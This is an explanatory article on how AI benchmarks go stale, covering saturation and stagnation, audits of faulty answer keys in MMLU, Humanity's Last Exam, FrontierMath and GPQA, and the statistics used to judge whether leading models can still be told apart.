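# Stale AI benchmarks: how to tell when a test no longer measures current models

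## What makes an AI evaluation stale

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model, with a rule for marking the answers. When many people run the same evaluation on successive models, they usually call it a benchmark. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments, companies and researchers use them to judge what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

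An evaluation is stale when its reported result no longer reflects what current models can do. An unchanged test can become stale because questions that were hard two years ago are now easy, or because people keep citing a figure from an old study after newer models have come out. Stale results usually lead people to underestimate AI. They see a flat curve or an old failure and conclude that AI has stopped improving or can't do something it now can.

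### From tasks to a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks, also called test items. Each task is a question or job with a definite condition for success, and a grader checks each attempt. On a multiple-choice test, the grader only compares letters. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, the model receives a real issue report from an open-source Python project, and the grader runs a suite of tests on the model's fix. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The score is normally the percentage of tasks passed.

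That percentage also depends on the scoring rule. A model that succeeds 75% of the time on every task scores 75% if it gets one attempt at each, 42% if it must succeed three times in a row, and 98% if one success in three tries is enough.

A model also takes a test through a harness, the software that feeds it tasks, gives it tools such as a web browser, and manages what stays in its working context during a long job. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and records the grades, from the agent harness, which lets the model act, and points out that any test of "an agent" tests the model and harness together. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance through the wording of the prompt, the tools, the computing budget, and the reasoning setting (how much the model works through a problem before it answers). Poor elicitation can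 hide a model's abilities. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, stresses this risk in its advice to outside evaluators.

### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

As models improve, their scores on a fixed benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. When every task is too hard, bad and very bad models all score zero, or about 25% by guessing if each question has four options, and when every task is too easy, good and very good models all get full marks. The benchmark can therefore compare only the models in between. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adds in its summary *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that models now pass through this middle range very quickly.

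The paper behind that summary, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), writes the curve as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$ on the same scale, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty.

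If the slope is 1 and capability rises in equal steps of 1 from the 50% point, the scores run 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%. The model improves by the same amount each time, but the gain in score shrinks from 23 points to 3, so a plot of the scores over time shows a slowdown that did not occur. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so even a steep stretch or a bend in the middle of the curve is poor evidence about the speed of progress.

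A test's design partly determines how long its useful middle stretch lasts. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models near that level but hardly any differences elsewhere. If they range from easy to very hard, the test covers a wider range of ability, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

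The same post estimates how much precision a test loses near the top of its range. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks to place models on a single scale. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark would fix a model's place on that scale to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% would fix it only to within about 4. This is a toy calculation that assumes equal noise at every score level. Real scores scatter less near the ends, so the 4 is probably too large. The formula also treats capability as a single number, which Epoch AI concedes is an oversimplification.

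### Three kinds of staleness

A test is most plainly stale when it no longer separates the leading models because they all score near its ceiling. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "clearly saturated". Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, dates the test to the end of 2023 and argues in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models did not really exhaust it until winter 2025. GPQA outlasted several mathematics tests that were saturated as soon as the first reasoning models appeared.

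Sometimes the tasks or the answer key are at fault. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the task's designers had foreseen. Other tasks are unfair from the start. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work at the command line, exposed the problem of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the grader checks only one location. Some answer keys are also out of date because the facts have changed since they were written.

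A flaw present from the start may have little visible effect for years. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 are broken. A model that would score 20% if every task worked scores 19%, while one that would score 100% scores 95%. The missing five points then look like a limit of the model.

A sound, hard benchmark with a correct answer key can still yield a stale result if researchers run it on old models or with weak settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives the example of a 2026 paper that tests GPT-4o-mini with a bare prompt and no worked examples, at a time when GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 offer reasoning and tools. Such a paper may report its numbers correctly, but its result becomes misleading when its abstract or a newspaper turns "GPT-4o-mini failed" into "AI fails". The audit in *Frontier Lag* found that the median published study tested models well short of the frontier,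 meaning the most capable models available at a given date. The audit did not rerun any of the tests, so it does not show whether a frontier model would have passed them.

A benchmark can have several of these faults at once, and each needs a different fix. A wrong answer key still has to be corrected if harder questions are added, and scores from a 2024 model are still out of date after the key is corrected.

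### Plateau, saturation and stagnation

A plateau is a period in which the best score on a benchmark barely rises, whatever the cause. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines two narrower terms, saturation and stagnation. In both, the leading models score so close together that chance could account for the differences. The benchmark is saturated if those scores are also near the maximum possible, and stagnant if they are well below it.

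A hypothetical example shows how much that second condition matters. Suppose five leading models score between 94% and 95% on one test of 500 questions, and between 30% and 31% on another of the same size. Chance in the selection of questions would typically shift a score by about one percentage point on the first test and two on the second, so neither test can rank the five models.

Saturation is the natural explanation for the cluster of scores at 94–95%, since perhaps one in twenty of the answers in the key is wrong and no model can do better. But if the whole key is right, each of these five models still misses 25 to 30 questions, and those questions may require a skill that all five lack.

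The cluster at 30–31% has more possible explanations. The models may all lack one ability that most of the tasks require, and a new training method might lift the next model to 60%. They may all have run in a harness that cut them off too early. If the questions have four options each, 30% is barely better than guessing, and the test is too hard to show differences between the models. Or two thirds of the tasks may be broken, in which case 31% is close to the real maximum and the benchmark is saturated despite the low scores.

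SWE-bench Verified is a milder real-world case. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that many of the tasks models kept failing had tests that rejected working solutions, so part of the plateau in scores came from faulty grading.

To tell saturation from stagnation, readers need to know the highest attainable score, which leaderboards do not list. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that reliable estimates of it are rare. Their saturation index uses the best score so far instead, so it can be high for models tightly clustered at 30% as well as at 95%. Human performance cannot substitute for the highest attainable score either, because models can surpass it and still differ measurably from one another, in which case the test is still useful for comparing them.

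Saturation can be good news. If a test is valid, meaning it measures the ability it claims to measure, the models at its ceiling may simply have mastered the task. Burnham, speaking for himself on the Epoch AI podcast, says "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He thinks even a test that models max out on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Anthropic suggests reusing saturated tests as regression tests, which check that a new version of a system can still do what the old one did.

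A full score is limited evidence of mastery. Top marks on GPQA are good evidence that a model can answer hard science questions of that sort, but much weaker evidence that it can do a scientist's job. Models with equal scores may also differ in robustness, which the test was not designed to measure.

### A survey from 2022

Researchers were already studying plateaus in benchmark scores before ChatGPT's release. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., *Nature Communications*, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of such results. The researchers traced record scores over time for the 654 benchmarks with at least five successive records over a year or more, and used a clustering algorithm to sort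 the curves by shape. Some benchmarks use several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves.

| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Illustration in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | ImageNet (recognising images) |
| Early rise, then a long halt ("saturation/stagnation") | 378 | UCF101 (recognising actions in video) |
| Flat for a long time, then a sudden rise | 241 | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

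The middle group includes both saturated and stagnant benchmarks, because the shape of a curve can't distinguish them. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes for a long halt: technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached a real ceiling. Lost interest is the easiest to overlook, since a record also stays unbroken when nobody submits a better model. Akhtar and colleagues encountered a similar problem more recently, because many leaderboards omit recent releases.

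The 241 curves in the bottom row, more than a fifth of the sample, stayed nearly flat and then jumped. Anyone who had said during the flat years that progress had reached its limit would have been wrong.

These proportions may not carry over well to current models, because the survey covers an earlier generation of systems, many of them specialised for one task. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of all record results, and barely half of its benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

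### Terms without an agreed meaning

The field still lacks settled terms. Some evaluators treat "benchmark" and "evaluation" as synonyms, while others use "evaluation" only for the whole testing exercise. Akhtar and colleagues note that "saturation" has no agreed operational definition either. It can mean that models perform near human level, that scores reach a fixed ceiling, or that the best models no longer differ statistically. In a 2026 call for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

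Two further terms, "near-threshold" and "stale degree", appear to have no agreed definition for benchmarks. Despite its name, *StaleBench* (2026) is about whether an AI agent's memory returns an outdated version of a fact, not about stale benchmarks. The working definitions below combine parts from published research, but no standards body has adopted the combination.

The usable ceiling is the score a perfect solver would get, given the benchmark's broken tasks and the errors in its answer key. Headroom is the usable ceiling minus the best current score. A near-threshold indicator is a warning that the best score is close to the level at which the benchmark stops measuring current models. (This threshold is unrelated to the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards.) A stale-degree indicator measures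 how far a reported result lags current models, in points on a scale such as the ECI, in months, or in model generations.

If 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken, its usable ceiling is 95%. A best score of 93% then leaves 2 points of headroom, rather than the 7 it would leave if the ceiling were 100%.

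## Estimating the highest score a benchmark can give

The usable ceiling depends on how many of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, and on how often a perfect solver gets credit for a faulty task anyway. Call the faulty fraction $e$ and the chance of credit $g$. A perfect solver passes every sound task, so its expected score is

$$\text{usable ceiling}=(1-e)+e\,g$$

If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong and the solver never matches a wrong one, the highest score it can get is 90%. If it matches a quarter of the wrong answers, it gains 2.5 points and can score up to 92.5%.

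The right value of $g$ depends on the question format and the fault. If the answer is a long number and the key is wrong, a solver who works out the correct number has almost no chance of matching the key, so $g$ is about 0. If a four-option question is too garbled to solve, the solver has to guess, so $g$ is 25%. If a multiple-choice question lists the correct option but the key marks another, a perfect solver picks the correct option and gets no credit, so $g$ is 0. The value can also exceed 25%, for example when the mistake is an obvious misprint and the solver can tell what the author meant. Anyone unsure of $g$ can compute the ceiling for both 0 and 25%. The two results differ by 2.5 points when $e$ is 10% and by 10 points when $e$ is 40%.

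### How to audit a benchmark

Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, sorts faulty questions into ambiguous ones, ones with a wrong key, and ones where the grader goes wrong, for instance by rejecting "4.00" because the key has "4". Finding them by hand is expensive. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was for years the standard test of a model's general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Auditors can save effort by starting with the questions the best models fail, since faults are more common there. An audit along these lines has five steps:

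1. Run the strongest models and separate the tasks they fail from the tasks they pass.
2. Draw a random sample from each pile, with a larger share from the failed one.
3. Have at least two experts solve each sampled task blind, meaning without seeing the answer key or the models' answers. People who have seen an answer tend to find reasons for it.
4. Where the experts disagree with the key, show them the key and have another expert decide who is wrong.
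5. Estimate the fault rate in each pile with a confidence interval, multiply it by that pile's share of the benchmark, and add the results to get $e$.

The fourth step is included because experts also make mistakes. In GPQA, specialists who answered one another's questions agreed with the question's writer only 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist's own comments showed that they had made a mistake, and discounting these mistakes raises agreement to 74%. Some of the remaining disagreements may also come from unnoticed mistakes.

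An example shows why the audit needs both failed and passed tasks. Suppose the best model fails 120 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks, and auditors check 50 of those failures and find 30 faulty tasks. The fault rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. Applying that rate to the whole benchmark would put the ceiling at 40%, although the model already scores 88%. The failed tasks are only 12% of the benchmark, so they contribute about 7.2 points to $e$, or between 5.5 and 8.7 points over the interval.

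Some of the 880 passed tasks may also be faulty. A model can match a wrong key because it makes the same mistake as the author, or because the answers were in its training data. Suppose the auditors check 50 passed tasks and find one faulty. That adds 1.8 points to $e$, bringing it to 9% and the ceiling (with $g$ at 0) to 91%. But one fault in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, so faulty passed tasks could account for as much as 9 points of error. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about these tasks, so further checks would help most there.

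### MMLU

The best-known early audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), covered all 57 subjects instead of only the questions that models failed. Annotators labelled each question in a subset of MMLU by type of error and, where they could, checked it against its source to confirm the fault. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, grew to 5,700 questions. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, but the rate varied widely by subject, and in virology 57% of the questions they examined had one.

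With four options per question, an error rate of 6.49% puts MMLU's ceiling between 93.5% ($g$ = 0) and 95.1% ($g$ = 25%). *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth* (Ghosh, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1 at 92.3% and GPT-5 at 92.5%. On these figures, the two models were only 1 to 3 points below the ceiling.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Its makers kept only questions that leading models failed, which selects disproportionately for faulty questions, as an audit of failed tasks does. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Filtering with better models raises the error rate further, unless reviewers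 catch the errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. The Decoder reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit found peer-reviewed papers contradicting around 30% of the official answers and supporting around 50%, while the verdict on the other 20% depended on interpretation.

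The highest possible score on these questions is therefore about 70% if only the contradicted answers are wrong, and about 50% if a perfect solver is also marked wrong on every disputed question. An answer that conflicts with the literature isn't necessarily wrong, since published papers can be wrong too. The rate for chemistry and biology also doesn't apply to mathematics, where the questions have different authors and a different kind of answer.

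Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. First, outside specialists judged each question, along with its answer and written explanation, and several leading models attempted it eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision and passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain" because the experts could not agree or nobody involved had the right knowledge.

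The 1,143 revised questions are 46% of the exam, but $e$ is smaller than that because some needed changes only to the explanation, which graders ignore. The change in scores gives a better estimate. Correcting text-only questions with errors in the wording or answer raised the models' accuracy on those questions by 30 to 40 points. Accuracy across all text-only questions rose by about 8 to 11.5 points. If nothing else changed, dividing the second gain by the first gives the share of text-only questions corrected in this way. For five of the seven models in the results table, that share is 26%.

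Before correction, the models had received credit for 8% to 20% of these questions. That range is a rough estimate of $g$ and probably too high, since some of the questions were badly worded but had the right official answer. With $e$ at 26%, the ceiling is between 76% and 79% if all the uncertain questions are sound, and below 50% if they are all faulty. Even after a large audit, a perfect solver's score on the original exam is still uncertain by more than 25 points.

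Some of the corrections are also open to doubt. The specialists judged the official answers instead of solving the questions blind, and language models suggested some of the repairs, so the new key may favour answers that models tend to give. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the target accepts when the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than always", because small numerical differences arise on real chips. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is the theoretical result, though an engineer could reasonably defend the original answer.

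### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate in its own FrontierMath benchmark were far too low. When it released the benchmark, it thought 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives 10% as a conservative estimate, at a time when Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the revision of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest. This left 338 of the original 350 problems. Miller's news report, *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* (2026), puts the share with errors at one-third.

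FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so $g$ is close to 0. If each of these errors would have made a perfect solver lose the point, the ceiling of the old version was 58% on Epoch's figure and 67% on Miller's. Some of the errors may have been harmless, which would make the ceiling higher.

Counting the problems that models have already solved gives a lower bound for checking such an estimate. If a model has solved a problem, it must be possible to reach the answer marked as correct, provided that the answer can't be guessed and hasn't leaked. In October 2025 Epoch pooled well over a hundred runs of different models on the lower three tiers and found that 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once, so the ceiling for those tiers was at least 57%. The revision later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, which would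 also put the ceiling at 57% if all those faults had made the problems impossible to score on. The match is partly luck, since some of the solved problems may have been among those Epoch later corrected.

In October, Epoch AI had estimated that repeated runs of all its models would solve at most 70% of the problems. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for models of that time. If the real error rate was near 42%, many of those problems may have been broken.

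Stronger models also help auditors find errors in a benchmark. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models exposed mistakes in two problems. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved both, but the grader had marked its answers wrong. When models get most problems wrong through their own errors, a wrong answer is little evidence that a problem is faulty. Once they solve most of the sound problems, each remaining failure is worth checking. An error estimate made when a benchmark was new should therefore not be trusted once models approach the top score.

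Correcting the two exams raised scores but did not change the models' rankings much. All seven models in the HLE-Verified results kept their places, and *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, describes the FrontierMath rankings as broadly intact. A faulty benchmark can therefore rank models correctly while badly understating what they can do. Programming benchmarks can have high fault rates too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

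### GPQA and scores above the estimated ceiling

Models sometimes score above the ceiling estimated from an audit. This seems to have happened on GPQA Diamond, the 198 GPQA questions with the strongest expert agreement. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned summary, describes an independent audit of GPQA and two other tests. The audit found up to 12% of questions faulty, and the best models scored around 98% on the cleaned versions. According to the summary, the faults caused an apparent limit of 92–93% on GPQA Diamond. But Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%.

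A score of 95.45% means 189 right answers out of 198. If 12% of the questions (about 24) were faulty, a perfect solver who guessed on those would expect to get about 180 right. To reach 189, it would have to match the answer key on 15 of the 24 faulty questions, which would almost never happen by random guessing.

One explanation is that the audit was too strict and counted questions as broken even when a good solver could still give the intended answer. The 12% may also belong to one of the other two tests. Another explanation is that solvers can guess the intended answer despite the error. A physicist who examined a GPQA question with a wrong coefficient could still tell which option was meant, because the others failed basic conditions. The answers may also have leaked into the models' training data, because the questions have been in circulation since 2023.

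An auditor can separate these explanations by having new experts answer, blind, the "faulty" questions that the model got right. If the experts also give the official answer, either the audit was too strict or the error is guessable. If they don't, and the official answer is wrong in an arbitrary way that no reasoning would lead to, the likely cause is a leak.

When a benchmark's maker withholds some questions or solutions, comparing scores on the shared and withheld parts is a more direct test for leaks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has all 290 problems in the lower three tiers, but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the lower-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4,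 the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those Epoch withholds. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that access had helped.

If leaks and guesses can be ruled out, the high score is stronger evidence than the audit. Nine missed questions out of 198 would then mean that at most 4.5% of GPQA Diamond's questions are faulty in a way that costs points, and that the benchmark's ceiling is at least 95.45%.

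### Tasks without a single right answer

Everything so far assumes that each task has a correct answer. A prompt such as "write a moving story about a lighthouse" has none, and a perfect solver's score then depends on how well it can guess what the judge wants. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts this in terms of information theory and defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

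$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

$X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the desired output. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the desired output is before anyone reads the prompt, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If there are eight equally likely outputs, $H(Y)$ is 3 bits. If the prompt rules out all but two of them, it removes 2 of the 3 bits, so $R^*$ is 2/3.

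A model receives only the prompt, so its output can't contain more information about the desired output than the prompt does. This follows from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, and holds for models of any size or design. Majumdar divides the shortfall $1-R^*$ into two parts. The first comes from context missing from the prompt, such as a user's style preferences or a company's codebase, and can be removed by supplying that context. The second comes from matters of taste with no fixed answer, so it remains no matter how much context is added. Creative writing has both kinds of shortfall, and formal proofs and arithmetic have neither.

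$R^*$ can't replace the usable ceiling in the earlier formula because it is not a percentage score. In the example with eight outputs, a perfect solver has to choose between two of them, so it produces the desired one half the time, not two-thirds. If the grader accepts either, the solver scores 100%. Majumdar makes the same allowance for code. Many programs can meet a specification, so the ceiling is 1 if any program that passes the tests counts as correct.

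To look for such ceilings, Majumdar used the best scores on existing benchmarks to compute Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, which is high when the top five models score close together. All the mathematics benchmarks with a high index had near-perfect top scores. Six of seven writing benchmarks had a high index, and most had top scores well below the maximum. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests with many ambiguous questions, resembled the writing benchmarks.

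This fits the theory and is a good reason not to treat a flat score of 80% on a writing test as proof that models lack some skill. But it doesn't establish that 80% is the ceiling, because a noisy judge would produce the same pattern. If a judge marks out of 10, random errors can only lower the score of a story that deserves a 10, so flawless stories average less than full marks. The same errors blur the differences between models. Judges can also be biased. Ghosh cites a study in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points. The models may also write about equally well and still have a lot to learn.

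The index is fairly crude for this purpose because, with Majumdar's settings, it treats small tests as very noisy. On a 100-prompt test, a top score of 80% and a fifth-best score of 70% would still count as high saturation.

Some easy experiments would narrow this down. Having the judge mark the same stories several times measures its noise. The judge could also mark published work by admired authors without being told who wrote it. If that work also scores 80%, the limit lies in the judging or the task and is weak evidence about the models' ability. Adding detail to the prompts, such as the intended reader and the preferred style, tests Majumdar's account more directly, because scores should rise if missing context was keeping them low.

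## Testing whether the leading models can still be told apart

A benchmark score is an estimate. If a 500-question test had used 500 other questions of the same kind, every model's score would have been slightly different, and a one-point gap between two models might have vanished or reversed. To find out whether a benchmark still ranks the leading models, an evaluator has to compare the gaps between their scores with the gaps that chance alone would produce.

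### The error in a score and in a difference

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. Researchers want to know the score a model would get on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far the observed score typically strays from it. When each answer is simply right or wrong, a score $s$ on $n$ questions has the standard error

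$$\text{SE}(s)=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

On 500 questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of 1.0 points and a score of 90% one of 1.3 points. For the gap between two models, the errors combine as

$$\text{SE}(A-B)=\sqrt{\text{SE}(A)^2+\text{SE}(B)^2}$$

which gives 1.7 points here. The gap of 5 points is 3.0 standard errors. By convention a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would show one that large less than 5% of the time.

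This calculation needs only the published scores and the number of questions. It also wastes information, since both models usually answer the same questions. Suppose model A scores 93% on a 500-question test and model B 90%. The standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, so a gap of 3 points isn't significant. But suppose the question-by-question results show that both models solve 440 questions and both fail 25, while A alone solves 25 and B alone solves 10. Only the 35 disagreements bear on which model is better. If $b$ is the number that only A solves and $c$ the number that only B solves, the paired standard error is

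$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

The standard error is now 1.2 points, so the same 3-point gap is 2.6 standard errors and statistically significant. Pairing helps whenever the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, and Miller recommends it wherever possible.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A reader without question-level results can therefore estimate the paired standard error from the first formula. Wang's data all come from tests that mark answers for correctness, so this may not hold for other kinds of tests.

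These formulas assume that errors follow a bell curve, and near the top of a benchmark models may disagree on too few questions for that to hold. The sign test is an exact alternative that treats each disagreement as a coin toss. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Akhtar and colleagues record OpenAI's o3 at 99.2% and the fifth-best model at 98.2%. If each model took the test once, they made 4 and 9 mistakes. The result would favour o3 most clearly if the other model missed the same 4 problems and 5 more. Five tossed coins all land the same way one time in sixteen, so even that result would not be significant, and no analysis of a single run can separate these two models on MATH-500.

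### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above also assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of its questions. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. For such tests Miller recommends the clustered standard error,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\ \sum_{i\neq j}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s)$$

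where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the marks on two questions in the same group and $\bar s$ is the average mark. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. In the extreme case, each group counts as a single question.

Miller found that, for Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, DROP is only as precise as a test of about 1,000 independent questions.

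Published standard errors may be too small for other reasons, such as the choice of prompt or judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

### Repeated runs

Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The variance of a score (its squared standard error) therefore has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the variation in answers. Running every question $K$ times and averaging the marks divides the second part by $K$ but leaves the first unchanged.

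Miller considers a case where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs of each question cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. Even an unlimited number would cut it by only two-thirds, so there is little point in going far beyond six. The evaluator has to average the runs of each question before computing the error. Answers to the same question are not independent, so six runs of 500 questions can't be treated as 3,000 independent answers.

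Averaging works best when combined with pairing. According to Wang, when models solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a gap between them has to reach 11 points to be significant without either technique. Either technique alone lowers that to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of questions, leaving mostly variation in answers, which averaging can reduce.

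Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report only the spread of the results. Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench for this, because the spread doesn't account for the choice of questions. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each repeats its own answers in every run, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. The spread between runs is zero, but a different set of 100 questions would typically shift each score by 5 points, so the 2-point lead is too small to show which model is better. The spread between runs is enough only if evaluators care about those particular questions and no others, as with a list of famous open problems.

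Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to reduce the variance in its scores. At a temperature of zero, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise have done so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would have been right only 40% of the time. Its answers to each question stop varying, but its average scores differ more from one question to the next. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that averaging repeated answers can't remove.

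### When a missing difference means something

Two models may differ in ability even when the gap between their scores isn't statistically significant, because a small test can miss large differences. By Miller's calculation, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. A test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, has the same chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points with one run or 7.5 points with ten. These figures assume that the questions vary widely in difficulty. When scores are near the ceiling, there is less noise, so a test can detect smaller differences.

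Comparing the first model with the fifth can make equally good models look different, because chance alone will put one first and another last. If five models are equally good and their errors are independent and of similar size, the gap between the best and worst scores exceeds 1.96 standard errors about 29% of the time. Reducing that false-positive rate to the usual 5% requires a threshold of about 2.7 standard errors.

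### The saturation index

Leaderboards seldom publish question-level results, so Akhtar and colleagues designed an index that needs only the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of questions $n$. They first replace $n$ with a smaller "effective" number,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n^{a},\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

and use it to compute the standard error of the gap between the two models. Dividing the gap by this error gives $R$, and the saturation index $S$ follows from $R$:

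$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

If the scores are identical, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap grows, $S$ falls towards 0. The study calls saturation very low when $S$ is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up. It uses five models because most leaderboards list only five to seven strong recent ones. The exponent $a$ is normally 0.5.

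The choice of exponent matters a great deal. Take a test of 500 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%:

| $a$ | Effective questions | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | $S$ | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.7 points | 3.02 | 0.0001 | Very low |
| 0.5 | 22 | 7.8 points | 0.64 | 0.67 | Moderate |
| 0 | 1 | 37 points | 0.13 | 0.98 | Very high |

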